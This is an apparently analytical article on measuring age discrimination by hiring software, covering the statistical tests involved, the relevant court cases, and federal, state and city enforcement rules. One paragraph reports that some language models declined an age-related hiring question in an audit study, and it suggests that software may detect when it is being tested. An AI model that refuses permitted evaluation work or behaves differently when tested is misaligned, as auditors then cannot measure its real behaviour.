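A simpler objection is that the ratio depends on how selective the employer is. If a tool advances 98% of younger applicants and 90% of older ones, the ratio is 0.92 and the tool passes, even though it rejects older applicants five times as often as younger ones. If it advances 2% of younger applicants and 1% of older ones, the ratio is 0.5 and the tool fails, even though the rates differ by only one percentage point.

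In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), Watkins, McKenna and Chen criticize researchers for taking the four-fifths rule of thumb out of a longer legal test, naming it the "disparate impact" metric, and building it into software for checking AI systems. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still describes four-fifths as the dominant legal test for adverse impact and calls its formula the disparate impact ratio. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) more cautiously treats a failing ratio as preliminary evidence that discrimination may be occurring. An employer can still lose in court if its tool passes, or win with a failing tool by showing a reasonable factor other than age.

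### A gap that opens at 50

Return to the original 1,000 applicants and divide the older group at 50.

| Age | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Ratio to under-40s | z against under-40s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 180 | 30% | | |
| 40 to 49 | 250 | 80 | 32% | 1.07 | −0.6 |
| 50 and over | 150 | 20 | 13% | 0.44 | 4.1 |
| All 40 and over | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 | 1.7 |

People in their forties did slightly better than those under 40, while people over 50 did less than half as well. Chance alone would produce a z of at least 4.1 less than once in 20,000 tries. The tool passed the earlier tests only because the better results for people in their forties offset the worse results for people over 50. Whether a court will consider the third row of this table depends on the jurisdiction.

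The leading decision in favour of examining age subgroups among the over-40s is the Third Circuit's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017). Pittsburgh Glass Works, which made car windows, dismissed about 100 salaried employees in March 2009 as the car industry slumped. Its unit directors chose whom to dismiss without training or written guidelines, and the company did not check the effect on any group. Several employees over 50 sued. Their statistician, Michael Campion, found little sign of harm to the over-40s as a whole, but the company had been more likely to dismiss people over 45, over 50 and over 55 than their younger colleagues.

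The trial court held that the law did not allow a claim on behalf of the over-50s alone, but the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reversed. Under *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers*, a worker can be a victim of intentional age discrimination even if they lost out to someone else over 40, and Chief Judge Smith extended that rule to disparate impact. He also relied on *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a Title VII case about a written test that Black employees failed more often. The state had argued that it promoted Black employees at a higher rate overall, but the Supreme Court rejected this "bottom-line" defence because the law protects individuals. Smith thought that, for the same reason, an employer could not defend a practice that harmed people in their fifties by showing that it favoured people in their forties.

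Smith added that a strict over-40 comparison can also hurt employers. If a practice harms only people over 65, the harm may be large enough to show up in the figures for everyone over 40, so a 41-year-old whom the practice did not affect would appear to have a case.

Three other appeals courts had refused such claims. In *Lowe v. Commack* (1989), the Second Circuit worried that any plaintiff could take her own age as the bottom of a group and argue that the employer had harmed that group. It imagined an 85-year-old suing an employer that had hired people in their late seventies. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1999), the Eighth Circuit objected that an employer making layoffs would have to achieve statistical parity among a "virtually infinite number" of age groups, and might have to consider age to do so, which the Act forbids. The Sixth Circuit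 agreed with the Second in an opinion that sets no precedent.

The Third Circuit replied that these concerns were about evidence and did not change what the statute means. A plaintiff must still identify a specific practice and show a significant disparity, and the employer can still raise its defence. The Eighth Circuit's point about taking age into account is also much weaker since *General Dynamics v. Cline*, because an employer may now adjust its tool so that more people over 50 advance.

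Other courts have since followed *Karlo*, but a rejected applicant needs to win on two disputed points, and few places offer both.

| Court | Claims by a subgroup such as the over-50s | Disparate-impact claims by outside applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | Allowed (*Karlo*, 2017) | Not settled by *Karlo*, which concerned employees |
| Seventh Circuit | Allowed (*O'Brien v. Caterpillar*, 2018) | Barred (*Kleber*, 2019) |
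| Second and Eighth Circuits | Refused | Allowed in older rulings |
| Sixth Circuit | Refused, without setting a precedent | Allowed in an older ruling |
| Trial judges in northern California | Allowed (*Zeman v. Twitter*, 2023) | Allowed (*Rabin*, 2017; *Mobley*, 2026) |

If the tool in the example rejected a 58-year-old woman in New York, her lawyers would have to rely on the bottom row of the age table, where the ratio is 0.83 and z is 1.7, and she would probably lose. In San Francisco, they could use the row above it.

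*Zeman* shows that the choice of age cutoff can determine whether a disparity is statistically significant. John Zeman, who was 63, lost his job at Twitter in the mass layoff after Elon Musk bought the company. He alleged that on 4 November 2022 Twitter laid off 149 of 248 employees aged 50 or over (60%) and 2,537 of 4,716 younger ones (54%). That difference is 1.936 standard deviations, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. He also alleged that Twitter laid off 24 of 33 employees aged 60 or over, and that the difference for this group was 2.154 standard deviations.

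In the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss and to Strike Claims*, Judge Susan Illston called the question "a close call" but let the disparate-impact claim proceed for everyone over 50. She reasoned that age is a scale, so a larger gap among the over-60s suggested that age might have mattered for the over-50s too. That was sensible at so early a stage, but the figure for the over-60s was fragile, because z would have dropped to about 1.8 if Twitter had kept one more of those 33 people. The parties settled in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Settles Age Discrimination Suit Over Musk's 2022 Mass Layoffs* (2025), so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

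### Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data

The example split the older group at 50 because 50 is a round number. A plaintiff's expert could instead try every age from 40 to 65 and present the one with the largest gap. Each test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of at least one. Tests on overlapping age groups are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but trying more cutoffs still raises it.

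The usual correction for multiple tests is the Bonferroni procedure, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In *Karlo*, the company's expert, James Rosenberger, counted five age groups and so required a significance level of 1%, which none of Campion's results met. The trial judge called Campion's method "data-snooping, plain and simple" and excluded his evidence.

Campion answered that he had tested a few logical age steps to see whether the risk of dismissal rose with age, rather than running every possible analysis and keeping the best result. Nearly all his tests had pointed the same way, which he compared to repeating an experiment. He had left out the over-60s because there were only 14 dismissals among them, too few for a test to detect much. The Third Circuit held that the trial judge had applied too strict a standard. Leaving out the correction might weaken an expert's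 evidence, but it did not automatically make it inadmissible, and the judge had to reconsider.

Campion had the stronger argument about the Bonferroni correction, which is too severe when each age group contains the next. But the trial judge was right to worry. McAllister notes that the over-50s came out worst in two of Campion's six analyses and the over-55s in the other four, so a lawyer could have picked whichever group suited the client. In a New Jersey case, *Petruska v. Reckitt Benckiser*, a dismissed employee based his claim on a cut-off of 47.7 years.

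McAllister proposes that judges admit only groups that start at a multiple of five and have no upper limit. In *Karlo*, the Third Circuit also ruled out groups with an upper limit, such as employees aged 50 to 55, because an employer that treats its oldest staff well is hard to accuse of preferring youth. Woodworth and Kadane, two statisticians whose work McAllister discusses, analysed one workforce and found moderately strong evidence of discrimination only against employees aged 54 and 55. Under *Karlo*, those employees could not sue as a group of their own.

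An auditor of hiring software can correct for testing many age cutoffs better than lawyers in a layoff case can, because applications keep arriving. She can find the cutoff with the largest gap in the spring applications, then test only that cutoff on the autumn applications. A gap that arose by chance will mostly disappear. The gap at 50 in the example would probably remain significant even without this second test. After a Bonferroni correction for 26 possible cutoffs, the significance threshold is about 0.2%, and the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is less than 0.01%.

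### Ages and scores without a dividing line

An auditor can also avoid dividing lines by treating age as a number. Logistic regression, one of the methods the Third Circuit mentioned, estimates how the odds of advancing change with each year of age:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × age

If b came out at −0.03, each extra year would cut an applicant's odds of advancing by about 3%, and thirty years would cut them by about 59%. This method uses everybody's exact age and needs only one test, so nobody can pick the age cut-off that gives the result they want. But it assumes a steady decline. In the example, the selection rate rises slightly in the forties and then falls sharply, which a single value of b describes badly. A plot of selection rates by age, drawn before any test, would show the drop.

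The court also mentioned proportional hazards models, which estimate how the risk of an event changes over time. These models suit layoffs better than a screening tool that evaluates each application once, because the same people stay at risk from one round of layoffs to the next.

If the tool produces scores, the auditor should examine them as well as who advanced. Suppose younger applicants average 60 points and older ones 57, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The gap between the averages is three points wherever the employer sets its cut-off, but the impact ratio changes with the cut-off.

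| Cut-off score | Younger applicants who pass | Older applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 76% | 0.90 |
| 60 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 70 | 16% | 10% | 0.61 |

A vendor that audits its tool at a cut-off of 50 can honestly report a pass, while a customer who uses the same tool with a cut-off of 70 will fail. Where recruiters work down a ranked list until they have enough candidates, there is no fixed cut-off, and the effective one rises as more people apply. Publishing the three-point gap in scores is therefore more useful than publishing a pass or fail at a single cut-off.

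### Who applied, and for which job

The impact ratio assumes that older and younger applicants are equally suitable on average. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, warns that equal selection rates mislead when one group contains a larger share of suitable people. Older applicants may well be more suitable on average, since they have had more time to gain the experience an employer wants.

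This calculation assumes that everyone the tool advanced in the example was qualified. If 60% of the older applicants and 40% of the younger ones were qualified, each group had 240 qualified people. The tool advanced 100 of the older ones (42%) and 180 of the younger ones (75%), a ratio of 0.56. If only 30% of the older applicants were qualified, the tool advanced 100 of 120 (83%), a higher rate than the 75% for qualified younger applicants.

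Researchers call the difference between these two rates, 42% and 75%, the equal opportunity difference. It is a good measure if someone can reliably judge who is qualified. Often the only record of who was qualified is whom the employer's recruiters chose in the past, and the survey recommends plain selection rates where such records are untrustworthy. It also points out that plain rates are easy to game. An employer could improve its ratio by advancing a random handful of older applicants, knowing that recruiters would reject them at the next step.

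Regression lets an auditor compare similar applicants by adding job-related facts to the equation, such as a nursing licence or years in claims work. If b is still negative, older people do worse than younger people with the same licence and experience. But any control can also hide the problem. Suppose the tool in the example marks down anyone who has worked for more than 25 years, and that all 150 applicants over 50 have done so and nobody else has. An auditor who controls for long careers will find that they explain almost the whole gap and that age explains almost none of it, even though the tool advanced only 13% of people over 50.

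An auditor who controls for the rule on long careers also assumes that the rule is reasonable, which the employer must prove under *Meacham* when a plaintiff challenges it. The auditor should control for things the job clearly needs, but not for the rule being tested, and publish the results with and without each doubtful control.

The make-up of the applicant pool can distort an audit. If a job advertisement puts off all but the most confident older people, those who apply will be unusually strong, and the tool may advance them at a high rate while still scoring them lower because of their age. Under the Guidelines, a large gap in selection rates may be excused if special recruiting made the pool untypical, and a small gap may count if the employer discouraged people from applying. Repeat applications can also distort an audit because the z test assumes that each result is independent, and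 a hundred rejections of one person are much weaker evidence than one rejection each of a hundred people.

Pooling different vacancies can create a gap where none exists:

| Vacancy | Younger applicants | Younger who advance | Older applicants | Older who advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| B | 100 | 10 (10%) | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| Both | 600 | 210 (35%) | 400 | 70 (17.5%) |

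The tool treats the two groups identically for each job, but the pooled ratio is 0.5 because most older people applied for the job that was harder to get. Pooling can also hide a gap, as it did with race in the pymetrics records. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found the same effect with age when it ran ten bias tests on ten language models. On one test, the models leaned in opposite directions, so their average bias was close to zero even though individual models were clearly biased.

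An auditor can compare people within each vacancy and then add up the results, which keeps the benefit of a large sample. For each vacancy, she multiplies the number of people who advanced by the older group's share of applicants to get the number of older applicants expected to advance. That gives 240 × 100/600, or 40, in vacancy A and 40 × 300/400, or 30, in vacancy B. The expected total of 70 equals the number of older applicants who actually advanced, so there is no gap. Statisticians call this the Mantel-Haenszel test. It would suit a vendor whose customers each receive too few applications to test alone. The Guidelines similarly allow small employers to use evidence from the same procedure in comparable circumstances elsewhere. An overall gap of zero can still conceal one employer whose settings harm older people and another whose settings favour them, so the auditor should also look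 at the separate figures.

An audit's result can also depend on which stage of hiring it measures. *Applied and Filtered*, the audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found similar hiring rates across age groups but differences at the shortlisting stage. Applicants aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate, so an audit by age alone would have found no problem for that group. But the agency shortlisted 13.3% of the men in the group and 10.4% of the women, and this was the only age group in which the gap between the sexes failed the four-fifths rule.

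### Paired test applications

All these methods use records of real people to try to estimate what would have happened if an applicant had been younger. An auditor with access to the tool can test this directly. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) does so by sending matched, invented applications to the software instead of to employers.

Suppose an auditor submits 500 résumés twice, once with a recent graduation date and once with a date thirty years earlier. In 140 pairs both versions advance and in 335 neither does. These pairs reveal nothing about age. In the remaining 25, the younger version alone advances 20 times and the older version alone 5 times. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that disagree:

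z = (20 − 5) ÷ √(20 + 5) = 3

The younger versions advance 160 times (32%) and the older ones 145 times (29%). The impact ratio is 0.91, a comfortable pass, but the date did change the outcome. In 20 pairs only the younger version advances, and in 5 only the older one does. Random variation between runs also produces disagreements, but it should produce them equally in both directions, so it cannot easily explain this split. An auditor who treated the younger and older versions as two unrelated groups would get a z statistic of about 1.0 and conclude that nothing was wrong. Pairing removes the differences between résumés, which are much larger than the effect of the date.

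A paired test needs no record of anyone's age, and the employer can't blame the applicant pool for the result. But it covers only the details the auditor thought to vary. A tool that ignores graduation dates but penalises long careers would pass a test that varies only graduation dates. The test also doesn't show how many real applicants lose interviews because of their age, since that depends on how many are near the cut-off.

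The software may also detect that it is being tested. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined the hiring question on age. Claude refused 83% of the time on age and 8% of the time on social class. The auditor can't count a refusal as evidence of fairness, because a screening tool may not detect that age is involved when a graduation date appears among the other details in a résumé.

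### When nobody recorded the ages

Every figure based on real applicants requires their ages, which employers mostly don't have. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employment applications* (2013), 29 C.F.R. 1625.5, asking for a date of birth on an application form is not in itself a violation, but the request gets close scrutiny, much as under the rule on job notices. The form should refer to the ban on age discrimination so that applicants know the purpose is lawful. Most employers conclude that it is safer not to ask. The rule doesn't appear to prevent an employer from asking on a separate form that neither the recruiter nor the software sees, as many do for race and sex.

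The Uniform Guidelines probably strengthened the habit of leaving out age, because they call for records of selection by sex, race and ethnic group but not by age. Employers learn the birth dates of people they hire, for payroll and benefits, but not those of the applicants they reject. They therefore can't calculate a selection rate for each age group, which requires the number who applied as well as the number hired. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' own data in *Mobley* contain no ages.

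When birth dates are missing, auditors usually estimate the year of birth by subtracting 22 from the year of a bachelor's degree or 18 from the year of a high school diploma. Some of these estimates will be wrong, and putting applicants in the wrong age group makes a gap between groups look smaller than it is.

If the estimates put 10% of each group in the example on the wrong side of 40, the auditor's "older" group consists of 360 older people, 90 of whom advanced, and 60 younger people, 18 of whom advanced. In total, 108 of the 420 advanced, or 25.7%. In her "younger" group, 172 of 580 advanced, or 29.7%. The ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.87 and z falls from 1.7 to 1.4, although the tool's decisions have not changed.

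Near the threshold, these errors can change the audit's result. If the tool had advanced 92 older applicants instead of 100, the true ratio would be 0.77, which fails, but the same 10% of errors would raise the measured ratio to 0.81, which passes.

An auditor who knows the error rate can undo the damage. If 10% of each group are in the wrong place, the true numbers must satisfy two equations:

0.9 × older successes + 0.1 × younger successes = 108

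0.1 × older successes + 0.9 × younger successes = 172

The solution is 100 and 180, the original figures. The error rate is hard to determine. The employer could compare estimated and real ages for the people it hired, but they may not resemble the people it rejected.

Real errors also run mostly in one direction, because late graduates look younger than they are and very few people look older. If 10% of the older group are mistaken for younger people and nobody is mistaken the other way, the ratio in the example rises only from 0.83 to 0.84, because the group that the auditor labels "older" still contains only older people. This assumes that late graduates fare about as well as other older applicants. If the tool rewards recent degrees, they will do better, and leaving them out of the older group will make the gap look larger than it is.

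Applicants who leave the date off are harder to handle, because they do it deliberately. Suppose 100 of the 400 older applicants follow the common advice and omit the year, and 35 of them advance. Of the 300 who keep it, 65 advance, or 22%. If all the younger applicants gave a date and the auditor drops everyone without one, she will report a ratio of 0.72 and fail the tool. The ratio for all 400 is 0.83. The older applicants who omitted the year may have done better because the tool penalises the date, or because people who take careers advice write better résumés.

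Reporting a range would be more honest. Suppose ages are missing for 100 of the 1,000 applicants and that 28 of those 100 advanced, while the rates among everyone else are still 30% and 25%. If all 28 were young and the 72 who did not advance were old, the ratio would be 0.62. If the reverse were true, it would be 1.15. Both extremes are unlikely, and an auditor who knows something about the missing people can narrow the range a good deal. Without that knowledge, the auditor here can't rule out a serious disadvantage for older applicants or a modest advantage.

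## Federal retreat and the state and city rules on auditing

No federal rule requires employers to calculate selection rates or impact ratios by age. The main federal pressure to do so came from the EEOC, which could investigate a charge, demand the employer's records and have its own statisticians analyze them. In 2025 the agency stopped doing this for charges that concern only the effect of a neutral rule. Several states have strengthened their own rules, and New York City requires bias audits, though not for age.

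### Executive Order 14281

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, on 23 April 2025. The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies must give low priority to enforcing any statute to the extent that it includes such liability.

The order's reasoning is mostly about race. It holds that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers into "racial balancing". Its instructions are broader. The example laws they list include Title VII but not the ADEA, but the list is open-ended, and a later clause on state laws mentions age by name.

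An executive order can't amend a statute, and this one applies only so far as existing law allows. Judges must still follow *Smith v. City of Jackson* and *Meacham*.

### The closed charges

Within a month, the EEOC had dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar ones, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Under the September 2025 memorandum, staff were to close individual workers' disparate-impact charges by 30 September and send the workers "right to sue" letters by 31 October, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Recipients then had 90 days to sue, so for most of them the time ran out around the end of January 2026. The memorandum reportedly allowed a few exceptions with approval from the agency's leadership, according to Paretti's *EEOC to Close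 Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*.

The policy applies to charges based solely on disparate impact. An applicant who also alleges that the employer intended to exclude older people should still have that claim investigated. But applicants screened by software seldom have evidence of intent when they file.

Leah Cross, who delivered packages for Amazon in 2022, challenged the policy in court. She had told the EEOC that the company's delivery quotas left drivers no time to use a bathroom and that this harmed women more than men. The agency closed her charge on 29 September 2025, and she sued it three weeks later. Seyfarth says her charge included an age claim, but Public Citizen, which represented her, describes only a sex claim. HR Dive reported that she alleged the agency was closing ADEA investigations as well as Title VII ones, which brought age into the case.

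Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the suit on 25 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker's Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025). He held that Cross lacked standing because the closure caused her no injury that a court could recognise or repair. The agency was not enforcing anything against her, so she could not contest its choice of what to investigate. On that reasoning, a worker whose age discrimination charge the EEOC had closed would also lack standing. The judge noted that Cross could still sue her employer under Title VII, according to Bricker Graydon's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over EEOC's Dismissal of Disparate Impact Claims*.

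### A new enforcement plan

The EEOC's previous plan, meant to run until 2028, prioritized enforcement against discrimination by hiring technology, including automated recruiting tools and screening practices that disproportionately affect protected groups, according to Mayer Brown's *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan, Reorienting Agency Priorities* (2026). On 4 June 2026, the agency replaced it with the *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), under which it will not start or continue any lawsuit based on disparate impact. The agency's stated reasons are limited resources and the view that intentional discrimination is inherently more "egregious".

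The plan mentions the ADEA only in a footnote listing the laws the agency enforces. The chair's priorities are race and sex discrimination connected with diversity programmes, discrimination against American workers, single-sex spaces and religious liberty. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat left on the commission, denounced the plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that may contain biases.

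The EEOC can still act on an age limit written into software. Openly discriminatory policies are among the plan's priorities, and the listed categories do not limit what the agency may pursue. Another case like iTutorGroup would therefore fit the plan, but a case about a model that had learned to mark down long careers would fit only if there were evidence that someone intended the result.

The EEOC has filed a modest number of age discrimination suits in recent years, with 7 in fiscal 2022, 12 in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, according to Mondaq. It filed one in the first half of fiscal 2026, but that is weak evidence of a decline because the EEOC usually files many of its suits just before its fiscal year ends in September.

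The EEOC has also taken its guidance on AI off its website. Seyfarth lists a May 2022 document on disability and the May 2023 document on Title VII, which encouraged employers to check selection software for adverse impact. Neither dealt with age, so older applicants lost no direct guidance. They may lose more from the agency's decision to eliminate the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists. A later administration could restore the guidance quickly, but it would need much longer to rebuild a staff able to analyse a vendor's data.

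In October 2026 the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, another document on neutral screening rules (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

### The constitutional argument, and why it fits age badly

In June 2026 the Justice Department gave the EEOC a constitutional reason for its new course. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's interpretations of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional.

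The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams on which white firefighters did better than others. Using the results risked a disparate-impact suit, so the city discarded them, and the Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful racial discrimination. The opinion argues that disparate-impact liability puts every employer in this position, and that the government may not push employers into decisions that the Constitution forbids the government to make.

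To avoid striking the statute down, they read three limits into it. An employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The claimant must prove that the specific practice alone caused the gap. She must also identify an alternative that would work equally well with less effect on her group.

None of this carries over easily to age. The argument depends on courts applying their strictest test to government decisions based on race, but they apply their most lenient test to decisions based on age. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court let a state retire its police officers at 50 because the rule was rationally related to a legitimate purpose. The ADEA also lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, as the Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline*. If New Haven had discarded an exam because older firefighters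 did badly on it, younger ones would have had no claim under the ADEA. An employer that adjusts its software to pass more people over 50 therefore doesn't face the conflict between two laws that the opinion describes for race.

The three limits also fit the ADEA awkwardly. The first resembles the defence of a reasonable factor other than age, though it is probably easier to meet than the EEOC's version of that defence. If courts adopted the opinion, employers might therefore find it easier to defend a race gap than an age gap, whereas until now the opposite has been true. The third limit would conflict with *Meacham*, which kept the question of whether a better alternative existed out of the ADEA test.

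The EEOC's retreat from challenging neutral rules that harm older people rests on the executive order and the agency's choice of priorities. The constitutional argument adds little support, so a future commission could reverse the policy on age without having to rebut the opinion.

According to Epstein Becker Green, the opinion binds only the EEOC, and the firm knew of no court that had yet considered the opinion's reading of Title VII. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers to expect the opinion's arguments in future lawsuits.

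### The Uniform Guidelines and the workforce reports

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, were apparently still in force in December 2026, but the EEOC was moving to withdraw them in two parts. According to Ogletree Deakins, it planned to withdraw the interpretive part, which explains how to judge a selection procedure, in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the withdrawal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have followed by early December. The other part, which requires employers to keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity, needs a separate proposal and a period of public comment.

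Other agencies adopted the Guidelines in 1978, and the EEOC's withdrawal does not bind them. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, citing the June opinion.

The Guidelines never covered age, so ending them hurts older applicants only indirectly. When a test had an adverse impact by race or sex, the Guidelines told employers how to validate it, meaning how to show that it predicts job performance. A vendor that had done that work would have evidence on whether its scores measured anything useful, and an older applicant's lawyer could ask for that evidence when the vendor's customer claimed that its scoring was reasonable. Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep their validation records anyway, because courts may keep applying the same principles after the Guidelines are gone.

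The EEOC also wants to end the workforce reports, known as EEO-1s, that it has collected since 1966. Private companies with at least 100 employees must file one each year. On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 1 to propose abolishing them (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The EEOC argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to improve their numbers, and that collecting race data from every large employer without any allegation against it may be unconstitutional. Opponents, including former Democratic commissioners, said the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The comment period closed on 24 August.

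Abolishing the reports does not make it harder for regulators to find employers with suspiciously few staff over 50, because the reports record race and sex but not age. A less prominent regulation under the ADEA, 29 C.F.R. 1627.3, matters more to older applicants. It requires employers to keep job applications and résumés for a year after the decision they relate to, and an auditor could estimate ages from the graduation dates in those files. None of the ten items on the EEOC's 2026 agenda concerns that rule.

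### What private applicants keep

Rejected applicants can still bring every claim they could before 2025, and courts remain split over whether applicants can sue for disparate impact. The EEOC's refusal to investigate does not delay an age suit, because the 60-day wait after filing a charge runs even if the agency never looks at it.

The EEOC could demand records from an employer before any lawsuit and at no cost to the applicant. A private lawyer starts with one client's rejection email, bears the cost of finding evidence, and gets the employer's data only after a judge has let the case proceed. Seyfarth, a law firm that defends employers, notes that plaintiffs' lawyers have been reluctant to bring large hiring cases because of the cost and the difficulty of identifying victims, and doubts that they will make up for the EEOC's retreat. *Mobley* is a counterexample, though Workday says the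 case still lacks age data.

In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that federal discrimination law could cover Workday. The new enforcement plan applies to such briefs too, so a similar one supporting applicants who allege disparate impact now seems very unlikely.

### Whether Washington can override the states

Section 7 of the executive order requires the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability based on characteristics "such as race, sex, or age". In December 2025 the president signed another order, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither order can override a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

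The argument that existing federal law overrides state law is weak for age discrimination. Section 14 of the ADEA preserves the power of state agencies to deal with age discrimination, and the Act's filing deadlines assume that many states will have their own laws. A federal suit can take precedence over a state proceeding about the same complaint, but this rule only determines which case goes first. The constitutional objection to state disparate-impact laws is about race, so it meets the same difficulty as the June opinion when applied to age. A state rule that covers race, sex and age together could still be vulnerable, because a court that blocked the part on race might also block the rest.

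### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is the best-known U.S. law requiring employers to audit hiring software for bias. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on a public website. The employer or agency must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

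The audit consists of selection rates and impact ratios, calculated for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The audit does not cover age, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 without this showing in the published figures.

Where a tool gives scores instead of passing or failing people, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone tested. This makes audits comparable but ignores the employer's actual cut-off. In the earlier example, 600 younger applicants average 60 points and 400 older ones average 57, with a standard deviation of 10. The overall median is about 58.8, and 55% of the younger group and 43% of the older group score above it, a ratio of 0.78. If the city added age to the law, an employer that interviews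 only people who score above 70 would publish a ratio of 0.78, although its true ratio is 0.61.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 may keep using it once it has published the figure. The published figure might help a plaintiff suing under another law, which gives employers a reason to decide that Local Law 144 does not apply to them.

The city's rules make that decision easy. A tool counts only if its output substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the rules define to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can easily check whether it is right.

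*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, examined how employers responded to the law in its first months. Student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

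That study covers the law's early days, but the New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 suggests that enforcement did not improve much. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints, and many of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law because a candidate who never received the required notice has no reason to suspect a violation.

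Local Law 144's fines are small for a large company. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500 each, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An older New Yorker who suspects a screening tool of discriminating against her is better off suing under the city's general Human Rights Law, which protects job applicants from age discrimination and allows disparate-impact claims. Local Law 144 preserves her right to sue under that law but does not provide evidence for such a claim.

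### California and Illinois

California took a different approach in regulations that took effect in October 2025, which apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. That law protects applicants and employees aged 40 or over. The definition of these systems includes software that scans résumés for particular terms and software that directs job advertisements at particular groups. The regulations define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, a definition that seems to fit graduation year.

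California does not require an audit, but if an applicant sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. An employer with no tests has to explain their absence. This seems a better incentive than a public summary that nobody checks, because it covers age and rewards an employer for fixing a problem as well as measuring one. Its weakness is that the results stay with the company unless the state's Civil Rights Department or a plaintiff obtains them, and, as in *Mobley*, attorney-client privilege may protect them until the employer relies on them in court.

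Employers in California must also keep the data from these systems for four years, compared with one year under the ADEA. The longer period matters to applicants who learn only later that software scored them.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, which took effect in January 2026. Employers may not use artificial intelligence in recruitment, hiring or other employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, including by age. They also may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and they must notify people that they are using AI for these purposes. The law requires no audit and does not mention graduation dates.

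This could matter a good deal in Chicago, where *Kleber* prevents rejected applicants from bringing disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. But the Illinois provision applies to "recruitment" and "hiring" while forbidding AI that has the effect of subjecting "employees" to discrimination, so someone will probably argue that it does not cover outside applicants. The argument ought to fail, because a ban on discriminatory effects in recruitment would protect hardly anyone if it left out the people being recruited. The court in *Kleber* accepted a similar reading, but the sentence it was interpreting does not mention hiring.

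### Newer state laws

According to Epstein Becker Green, New York and New Jersey expanded disparate-impact liability under their discrimination laws in December 2025, citing the executive order as the reason. Both states' laws protect applicants as well as employees, and both cover age, including for people under 40. These general rules apply to software as they would to a paper test. They let a rejected applicant bring a claim, but do not require anyone to test whether a tool's results differ by age.

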